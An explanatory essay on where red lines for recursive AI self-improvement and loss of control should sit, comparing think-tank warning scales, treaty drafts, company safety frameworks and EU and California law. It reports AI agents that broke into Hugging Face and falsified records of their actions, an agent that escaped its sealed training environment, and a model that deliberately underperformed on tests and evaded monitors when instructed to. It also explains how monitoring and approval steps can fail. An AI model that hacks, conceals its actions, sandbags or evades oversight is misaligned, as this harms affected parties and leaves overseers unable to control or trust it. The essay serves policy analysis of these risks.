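The commentary adds four "gates". The most useful is the one for evaluation, which would ensure that no single system proposes a change, makes it and judges the result. Of all these proposals, this comes closest to protecting the evaluator. A person would also have to approve every major change before deployment.

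### Warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has looked for signs of danger that could appear before any single line is crossed. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks and lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. It places recursive self-improvement under drift, as a possible result of systems modifying their own design or training.

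Their scale runs from Level 0, with no indicators anywhere, to Level 5, where control has fundamentally failed and corrections no longer work. At Level 1, indicators appear only in research or controlled tests. Levels 2 and 3 cover isolated and then repeated incidents in real use. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

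The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale because it has features of both Level 1 and Level 4. The agents seized other people's computers and falsified records of what they had done. They also coordinated without permission, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count as a form of manipulation. The incident therefore showed three indicators (harm, concealment and manipulation), as at Level 4. But the agents were taking part in a test, and the scale places tests at Level 1, which works only if a test's effects are contained within it.

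In June 2026, commenting on a proposed American framework for governing advanced AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2026) objected that recursive self-improvement and loss of control both lack agreed methods of evaluation. In August, it started a project, funded by an $875,000 grant, to find workable thresholds (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In the project's description, *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, IST acknowledges that experts disagree on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause.

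### Stopping well before self-improvement

One response to not knowing where the danger begins is to stop well short of it. *A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024, aims to remove the risk of extinction from AI for at least 20 years. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) summarises the plan as four conditions: no AIs that improve AIs, no AIs that can break out of their environment, no AIs without known bounds, and a cap on general intelligence to keep systems below superhuman level.

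Taken literally, the condition on improvement could ban a spelling checker in a programmer's editor, so the planners limited it to "found" systems. These are systems produced by a mathematical search, such as the training that sets a neural network's weights. Code that a person writes is exempt. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a chip and often makes it faster, could therefore still help to build an AI model, but Claude could not. The critic still considered the conditions costly and unpopular, and suspected that any version of the improvement condition mild enough to be adopted would be too weak to help.

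The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to lead to human extinction, would instead restrict the computing power used to develop AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Outside monitored sites, nobody could gather more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

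DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much training as the upper limit would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They would still let people use existing models.

A limit on compute alone would weaken every year as software improves. The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a training run three years from now could match one that uses about 16 times as much compute today. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence. Such research is much harder to check than a building full of chips, and the draft includes interviews and whistleblowers to help catch violations.

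Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before AI can automate AI research. They thought their agreement would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, but they saw no political will for it and warned that further progress could make it less effective. METR estimates that a year later Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Much of the margin that Scher and colleagues hoped to keep before AI research is automated has therefore gone.

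Another treaty draft would have countries promise to prohibit anything that materially advances towards superintelligence, on the grounds that nobody can be sure when further progress would produce it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes the draft and points out that, to justify the treaty, even someone convinced that superintelligence would be catastrophic needs further arguments that a treaty is the best way to prevent it and that governments must sign one now.

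### An agent proposes and a person clicks "approve"

Suppose an AI developer lets an agent tune the training of its next large model. The agent picks the data and settings, tries them on small models, and sends each plan to an engineer with a one-line summary and a predicted score. The engineer approves forty plans a week and has never rejected one.

Current practice is close to this. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, cites an OpenAI employee who said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct.

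The proposals give very different answers:

| Proposal | What triggers it | What must then happen | Verdict on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | A system able to copy or improve itself without approval and assistance | Developers must show that their systems cannot do this | Unclear, since a click is approval but hardly assistance |
| Global Call (example) | A system able to improve itself significantly without authorisation | A ban on developing or using it | Allowed |
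| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold One | Agents that matter more than half the staff | Two safeguards should already be in place | Allowed, but the engineer lacks the understanding that the first safeguard requires |
| Athens Roundtable | Real-time changes to weights | An outright ban | Allowed, because the next model trains separately |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Signs such as deception | A higher warning level and matching safeguards | No warning unless the agent misbehaves |
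| Huxiu | An agent that does most of the research | A licence and continuous audit | Allowed with a licence, if something else scores the plans |
| *A Narrow Path* | AIs that improve AIs | A ban | Banned |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | A ban | Banned, whoever tunes the training |

The Beijing statement is the hardest to apply. If the computers cannot start a run until the engineer clicks, the agent arguably cannot improve its successor alone. If the click only creates a record and the agent could start the run anyway, the agent has the ability the scientists wanted to rule out. An inspector who saw only the approval log could not tell which arrangement was in place.

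The inspector also could not tell whether the engineer had thought about any of the plans. Participants at the Athens Roundtable expected that, with military AI, it would always be difficult to verify whether a person was merely rubber-stamping a machine's decision. They also predicted that governments and companies would use superficial oversight to get round a red line. The main gap in the approval lines is therefore that they do not specify what a person must do for approval to count.

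The two bans avoid that gap, but they would treat this engineer the same as one who spent a week on every plan and refused half of them, so they would give developers no reason to supervise agents better.

### Would a precise line still mark the danger?

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the researchers were split over red lines, and even supporters expected problems in applying them.

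The main objection, as a forecaster at a nonprofit put it, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion it is supposed to prevent. The proposals support this objection. An inspector can check MIRI's limit on training compute, but every improvement in software changes how that limit relates to the danger. The Beijing line is closely tied to the danger, but no one has a test for it. Clymer and colleagues had the same problem with Threshold Two, which describes the feared outcome so directly that they could not find a way to measure it.

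Timing is also a problem. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that a line set too early could hold back beneficial work, while one set too late would be useless when people needed it. A researcher at a leading company expected that any threshold chosen at the time would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI would pass it and nothing much would happen. Events have partly supported this view. Someone in 2024 might well have set the line at AI writing most of a company's code, and Anthropic has since crossed that line without catastrophe. But the line would still have worked as an early warning, because it would have drawn attention to Anthropic's research at about the time it was speeding up.

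Those who want lines now reply that waiting for a perfect definition has its own risks. Safeguards take years to build, and the organisers of the Global Call argue that delay leaves fewer technical and political options. In case the initial thresholds are wrong, Scher and colleagues would let the coalition change them after the agreement takes effect. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy" because, unlike with expert judgement, everybody can see what the rule is.

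Almost all participants favoured transparency in some form, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often without being asked. They suggested requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research, and giving outsiders more knowledge of the models that companies use only internally. This fits with another finding, that half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best AI systems for doing research in-house.

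The interviews are better evidence of what researchers argue than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom they found through personal contacts, then used an AI model to sort their positions. The interviews also ended more than a year before METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic, which may have changed some researchers' views.

Transparency and red lines are less opposed than the interviews suggest, because people who receive a report still have to decide what to do about it. OpenAI's staff received an alert about their agents on 27 June 2026 and let the test continue. A limit agreed beforehand, even a crude one, would have required them to stop it.

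## Where do AI companies draw the line?

The largest AI companies have set such limits for themselves in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic's limit is reached when automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's is reached when progress is five times as fast or when it has a "superhuman" AI researcher, and Google DeepMind's when AI can replace any of its own research teams. Each company judges for itself whether it has reached its limit, and each can change that limit. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it may soon reach its own.

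METR proposed the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one. In most of these policies, the company names a capability threshold, tests its models against it, and says which safeguards it will need once a model reaches the threshold.

### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions of its own:

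- **Speed.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at double the baseline rate. The baseline is progress without significant help from AI, and the doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations.
- **Cause.** It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

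Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, training compute triples and software becomes three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Because yearly gains multiply, the threshold is a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9) in a year, not 18 (9 × 2).

The July version also settled how to treat a case in which other sources of progress declined while AI's contribution grew, so that the overall pace stayed the same but would have collapsed without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the steady pace might well continue. That makes sense if the aim is to detect an explosion. But a company in that position would depend on AI for most of its research, and its staff might understand little of the result, yet it would not meet the speed condition. It would reach the threshold only if AI fully replaced its researchers.

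Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security projects and systematic tests of Claude's alignment. A separate column of the policy sets out much more demanding standards for the whole industry. Developers should be able to argue convincingly that no state could steal their weights, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse the models, and that the models have no dangerous goals. They should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards alone.

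Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and good evidence that no competitor will soon reach the threshold. The second is when every competitor at the threshold has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead with OpenAI so close, and it would have to know a good deal about its rivals' internal safeguards to recognize the second situation.

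When a model crosses the threshold, the most definite consequence is an outside review of any risk report with major redactions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and sees nearly all of the report. The reviewer's comments are due within 30 days. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous.

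Anthropic's policy covers models that the company uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research on their own. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that such a model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

### Has Anthropic already crossed it?

According to Cotra, Anthropic says in its S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic-acceleration threshold. Cotra argues that Anthropic has already met it. She thinks METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled satisfies the speed condition, and METR's view that AI is the main reason satisfies the cause condition.

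The cause condition is easier to settle because automation only has to be a plausible explanation. The speed condition is a closer call. METR's central estimate puts the pace at just under twice its baseline, but the margin of error is wide and the policy uses a different baseline. Anthropic's engineers already had Claude Code for the last eight months of METR's baseline, so a baseline with no help from AI might be slower, which would push the ratio above two. The ratio would fall if Anthropic had an earlier, faster stretch that lasted three model generations.

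The word "expect" supports Cotra's reading, because Anthropic need not have measured a doubling if it foresees one. It comes close to saying that it does when it tells investors it may imminently meet the threshold. But the policy doesn't state how sure Anthropic has to be. In August, OpenAI faced similar doubts about its Astra models' hacking abilities. It announced that it "cannot rule out" the highest level, then applied stricter controls. By that standard, Anthropic has crossed its threshold, since METR's margin of error includes a doubling, but it has not if the policy requires proof.

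### OpenAI's two levels and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then have stronger security, mainly to prevent theft of the model.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can improve itself recursively, meaning that it can fully automate AI research. Either an early or a late sign is enough. The early sign is an agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The late sign is that OpenAI makes a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate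 safeguards.

OpenAI's late sign, a fivefold pace of progress, is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling. The two companies measure progress differently, but if OpenAI were speeding up as much as METR thinks Anthropic is, it would still be far from that pace. OpenAI's "High" level is hard to apply because it is vague. OpenAI's agents finish about a third of one-day tasks without help, which would be poor performance for a mid-career engineer, but they can work on dozens of tasks at once and an engineer can't.

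*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026) makes a similar complaint about "superhuman", because models already exceed people at some narrow research tasks and the framework does not specify what more the term requires. It also objects that OpenAI certifies itself. For GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested the risks from biology and hacking, but none tested self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company has since let four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work on site to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This improves outside scrutiny, but OpenAI still decides when a model has reached Critical.

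The framework is now out of date by OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, promised to revise it so that the safeguards cover training as well as release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety argument before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. A full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, is for now an "aspirational north star". OpenAI was still working on a framework to make these practices official.

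The most detailed account of what replaced the old approach is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026. It divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next:

1. **Research.** The model trains and works in sealed environments with no internet connection. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.
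2. **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for real work. It can reach the internet, the company's messages, its source code and its infrastructure, so alignment has to do more of the work.
3. **External deployment.** The public gets access, and OpenAI adds outside tests for its most capable models and investigations of misuse after the fact.

Under this approach, OpenAI judges whether the safeguards are good enough for the next stage, whatever the model's rating. OpenAI has to make this decision before a model gets access to the company's code, which the 2025 levels for self-improvement did not clearly require. But none of these documents gives new levels for self-improvement, so the 2025 levels still stand. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control among four large-scale risks but only partly covers internal deployment.

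### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3*, from September 2025, sets separate levels for speeding up AI research and for automating it. A model reaches the first when the company has used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. A company could pass the first level long before the second, and the second requires tighter security.

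That version also had levels for undermining human control. A model reached the first if it understood its own situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind could no longer rule out its seriously undermining control. At the second, it could do so even if the company monitored its written reasoning. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* merged the sections on research and misalignment. A model's stealth and awareness of its situation are now a "tracked" level, a new category, while the research levels remain "critical". Merging the sections is sensible because a model that does AI research has the best opportunity to corrupt its successors. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside analysis, welcomes the tracked levels but finds the new section on governance thin and the whole framework dependent on internal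 judgement.

Meta's framework of February 2025 had thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for loss of control. xAI's framework of August 2025 covered loss of control using a public test called MASK, which measures how often a model lies under pressure. xAI would deploy a model only if it lied in less than half the cases. This limit is strange because a model that lies 40% of the time would pass, and an honest model might still be able to escape. But it is the only limit in this group that an outsider with access to the model could check in an afternoon.

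| Company and version | What it measures | Level | Who decides | Required response | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ability and speed | Models could replace all researchers, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and trust | Outside review of heavily redacted reports; delay only in certain competitive situations | Covered |
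| OpenAI, April 2025, High | Effect on researchers | Like a mid-career engineer for everyone | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees | Stronger security | Partly |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | Ability or speed | Superhuman researcher, or five times the 2024 pace for months | As above | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Covered, including development |
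| Google DeepMind, research levels (2025 wording) | Speed and ability | Substantially faster progress; any research team replaceable | Internal governance bodies | Stronger security and a safety case | Covered if large-scale |
| Google DeepMind, control levels (2025 wording) | Ability | Could evade oversight enough to undermine control | Internal governance bodies | Monitoring of the model's reasoning, then methods still under research | Covered if large-scale |
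| Meta, February 2025 | Nothing for loss of control | None | None | None | Not covered |
| xAI, August 2025 | Behaviour in a test | Lies in half of cases or more | xAI | No deployment | Not specified |

### Three ways to notice too late

Suppose the payroll company wants a rule for when to stop its agent from retraining itself. It could set a threshold on ability, speed or behaviour, each of which can fail in a different way. Under an ability threshold, the company would stop the retraining when the agent passes a difficult test of its skill at training AI. Under a speed threshold, it would do so when better versions start to arrive twice as fast, and under a behaviour threshold, when an engineer catches the agent altering a test.

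An ability threshold gives the earliest warning in principle, because a model can have an ability before it uses it, but the company has to find the ability first. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for hacking, one level below Critical, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The public learned what the models could do from that attack rather than from a test. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought OpenAI had a lot to explain if this was not Critical. The article also reports the reply that the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system.

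The underestimate also weakened the safeguard against bad behaviour. OpenAI did not then monitor its models' reasoning in every run that used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company left out the model that escaped because it had underestimated that model's abilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

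A model might also hide an ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. It did this under instruction, and the card says Astra breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor. But the result makes a low score weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be.

Speed is harder to fake, and it measures what people fear, which is change that outpaces oversight. But a rate can only be measured after some time has passed. If the "several months" in OpenAI's late sign means three, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the sign was complete. Anthropic reduces this delay by counting a doubling that it expects, but its threshold then depends on a forecast, which is easier to dispute than a measurement. A speed threshold can also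 miss a single alarming model if the average pace is normal.

Behaviour is the most convincing evidence, but it comes latest, because the system has already acted. Whether that matters depends on how quickly people can respond. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's new safeguards, describes an agent that found a gap in its sealed training environment on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. It took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens the technical delay, but somebody still has to give the order, and in September most of the time passed after a person had started investigating.

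A threshold based on behaviour also depends on monitoring that can recognise the behaviour. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details in it. OpenAI reports no sign that Astra hides secret messages in its reasoning. Still, as monitoring gets harder, the threshold will tend to catch the systems that are worst at hiding what they do.

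### Do companies loosen their limits as they approach them?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies are deciding how much risk is acceptable, a decision that belongs to society. They write that risk analysis in the nuclear industry established accepted thresholds that people still use to judge dangerous systems. AI companies, they say, have substituted vaguer terms of their own and used an arms race to justify looser limits, which Khlaaf and West expect to lead to a race to the bottom. Their main concern is military use, but the argument also applies to the company frameworks. No level in the table specifies an acceptable probability of disaster, so nobody can calculate whether a safeguard is sufficient.

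Anthropic publishes a list of changes to its policy with its reasons, so the argument can be tested against them. In October 2024 it stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a "checkpoint" that only prompts further tests, because the abilities it had originally had in mind were not dangerous enough to need the next level of protection. OpenAI also set no separate threshold for replication in 2025. The companies' judgement looked reasonable when agents struggled with tasks as simple as copying a folder, but it looks worse now that agents have broken into computers to install copies of models. Nobody has yet shown that such copies can survive while people hunt for them.

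In May 2025, Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards to a model. The same month, it stopped requiring that level to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees could steal a model and that the main threats at that level did not depend on theft. This reasoning is coherent, but the timing is what Khlaaf and West would predict.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. The biggest change came in February 2026, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if the most careful developer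 stops, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models.

Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had relied on the old promises and that Anthropic had benefited from their trust. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change within Anthropic, replies that the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that ambitious public goals work better. He was not at the company when it made those commitments.

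Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, since whether a lone pause would help depends on its rivals too. But the argument does not fully explain the change, because the old policy already allowed for competition. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. The new policy changes what happens when evidence about rivals is poor, as it usually is. Anthropic previously had to pause unless it could point to a reckless rival. Now it can carry on unless it can show that it has a clear lead or that its rivals are all safer than it is. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and others race ahead, had not yet arisen.

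Anthropic reworded its automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications. In July it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Four months later, it told investors that it might be about to cross the threshold. In 2025 Anthropic had a separate, earlier level for the ability to automate entry-level research work, which would have given some warning before a dramatic acceleration. Successive rewrites removed that level from the table, though Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds.

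Not every change has loosened the companies' rules. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews, and in July it promised to disclose every redaction in its risk reports. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, put its largest planned training run on hold, and accepted, before it had proof, that its next model might reach the Critical level for hacking. These steps took time and money that a company that only wanted looser rules would not have spent.

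OpenAI's experience with hacking is the best guide to what a Critical rating for self-improvement might mean in practice, since its framework requires a halt to development in both cases. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical for hacking. It stopped many workloads, strengthened its security, and released the model on 3 September with the Critical rating confirmed. The framework allowed this because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI decides what is adequate, even though it also wants to release the model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection.

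The record therefore supports Khlaaf and West more strongly on consequences than on definitions. Anthropic's current standard of a doubling is still demanding and fairly precise, and it is more precise than Google DeepMind's "substantially" faster progress. But the obligation that follows from reaching it has weakened. The same executives who must obey Anthropic's policy also propose changes to it, which the board approves in consultation with the trust. This resembles the problem of an agent that can edit its own tests. Iacob and colleagues' system discards old scores whenever it replaces a judge. A company could do something similar for its readers by rating its current models under both the old and new wording each time it moves a threshold.

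## Where do laws and governments draw the line?

Neither the European Union (EU) nor California bans AI systems from improving themselves. Their laws use training compute to decide which developers must assess the risk of losing control and report certain incidents. The White House relies on voluntary promises, and China's most direct text on loss of control is guidance rather than law. All of these measures are weakest when a company uses an unreleased model to build its successor.

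### The EU's threshold and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models most strictly when they have "systemic risk". Under the current text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also add a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or impact. Developers of models in this group must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

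The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the figure should catch the most advanced models of the day, which come from a handful of companies. The experts who led the drafting of the accompanying Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes includes self-replication, self-improvement, and AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI, so it covers both a program that rewrites itself and a laboratory's series of models in which each develops the next.

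An appendix to the Code lists 14 capabilities that can create systemic risk. One is the ability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment", which would include an agent's edits to its scaffold. Others are the ability to automate AI research and to evade human oversight. The Code requires developers to look for these capabilities but does not prohibit them.

The Code requires a developer to set measurable levels of capability for each of four risks, including loss of control, with at least one level that its model has not yet reached. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, could not serve as such a level by itself, because the levels must be based on what a model can do. The developer may continue to develop, use or sell the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin. As written, this is stricter than most company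 frameworks because it applies to development and internal use as well as release, but the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

The tests may not support such a judgement. Under the Code, a model's test results should be a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere, but Uuk and colleagues found no study of loss of control that fully met that standard. They also warn regulators not to demand equally strong evidence for every risk, because a complicated danger will look less well established than a simple one even when it is just as serious.

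CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is binding and the Code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. A company that refuses to sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

### Does the AI Act apply to a model that stays inside the company?

The EU AI Act applies to AI *systems* that a company places on the market or puts into service in the EU, including for its own use. It applies to general-purpose *models* only when a company places them on the market, so a laboratory might argue that the law does not cover a model it never sells.

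*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) rejects that argument for most internal use. A model that does research inside a company needs tools and access to computers, which make it part of a system. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the Act covers a laboratory's research agent as soon as it starts real work in the EU.

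Recital 97 supports both sides. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that do not affect other people, but then says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" (quoted from the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). It also excludes models used only for research before they reach the market.

The Act also contains two research exemptions. One covers AI developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo interprets this narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research meant to improve a product. On his reading, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but an agent that makes the next model's training more efficient would not. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because scientific experiments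 can be very large, as the Large Hadron Collider is, and a discovery made out of curiosity may soon end up in a product.

The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a company places AI on the market or puts it into service. The Commission's first enforcement case depends on it.

### The Commission's first case

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. In October it sent questions to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and to Anthropic about a Claude model that had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily,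 but the Commission found these insufficient. Among other things, the Commission asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews's reporting on both sides of the legal dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU.

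Scannell's argument fits the wording better, at least for a model that nobody has yet used for real work. If the Commission can act only after an escape, as the official holds, then for models in testing the Act draws the line at harm that has already happened, even though the Code describes risks to assess beforehand. Pistillo's reading would let the Commission act sooner, but only once the company had put the model to work.

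*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. It also suggests that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission says only that it is studying the companies' replies.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, addresses internal use much more directly. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts most of its duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. Under a clause Pistillo quotes, they must assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models. They must also send regular summaries of those assessments to the state's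 Office of Emergency Services.

One kind of catastrophic risk is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only if this threatens to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The damage threshold is close to the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use to separate a deviation from a bounded loss of control.

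The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring counts even without injury, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. OpenAI's agents falsified records during a test of hacking, not deception, so the exemption might not cover them.

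The EU's Code sets a shorter deadline and applies even if nobody is hurt. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. OpenAI discovered on 19 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so its report under the Code would have been due by 24 July. In both places the deadline is counted from when the company finds out, so poor monitoring also delays the report to the regulator.

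SB 53 is binding, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, the EU's maximum would be $300 million.

### Lawsuits, a Senate bill and the White House Accord

Older laws also apply once someone has suffered harm. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A nonprofit had already sued under the state's computer crime law, in a case that OpenAI calls completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny. That law punishes people who *knowingly* use a computer without permission, so the court may have to decide what OpenAI knew while its agents were breaking in. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

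These cases could make developers more careful, and they don't require anyone to define self-improvement. But a court can only award damages or order changes afterwards. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) object to any system that develops its rules from experience like this, because a loss of control may be impossible to reverse.

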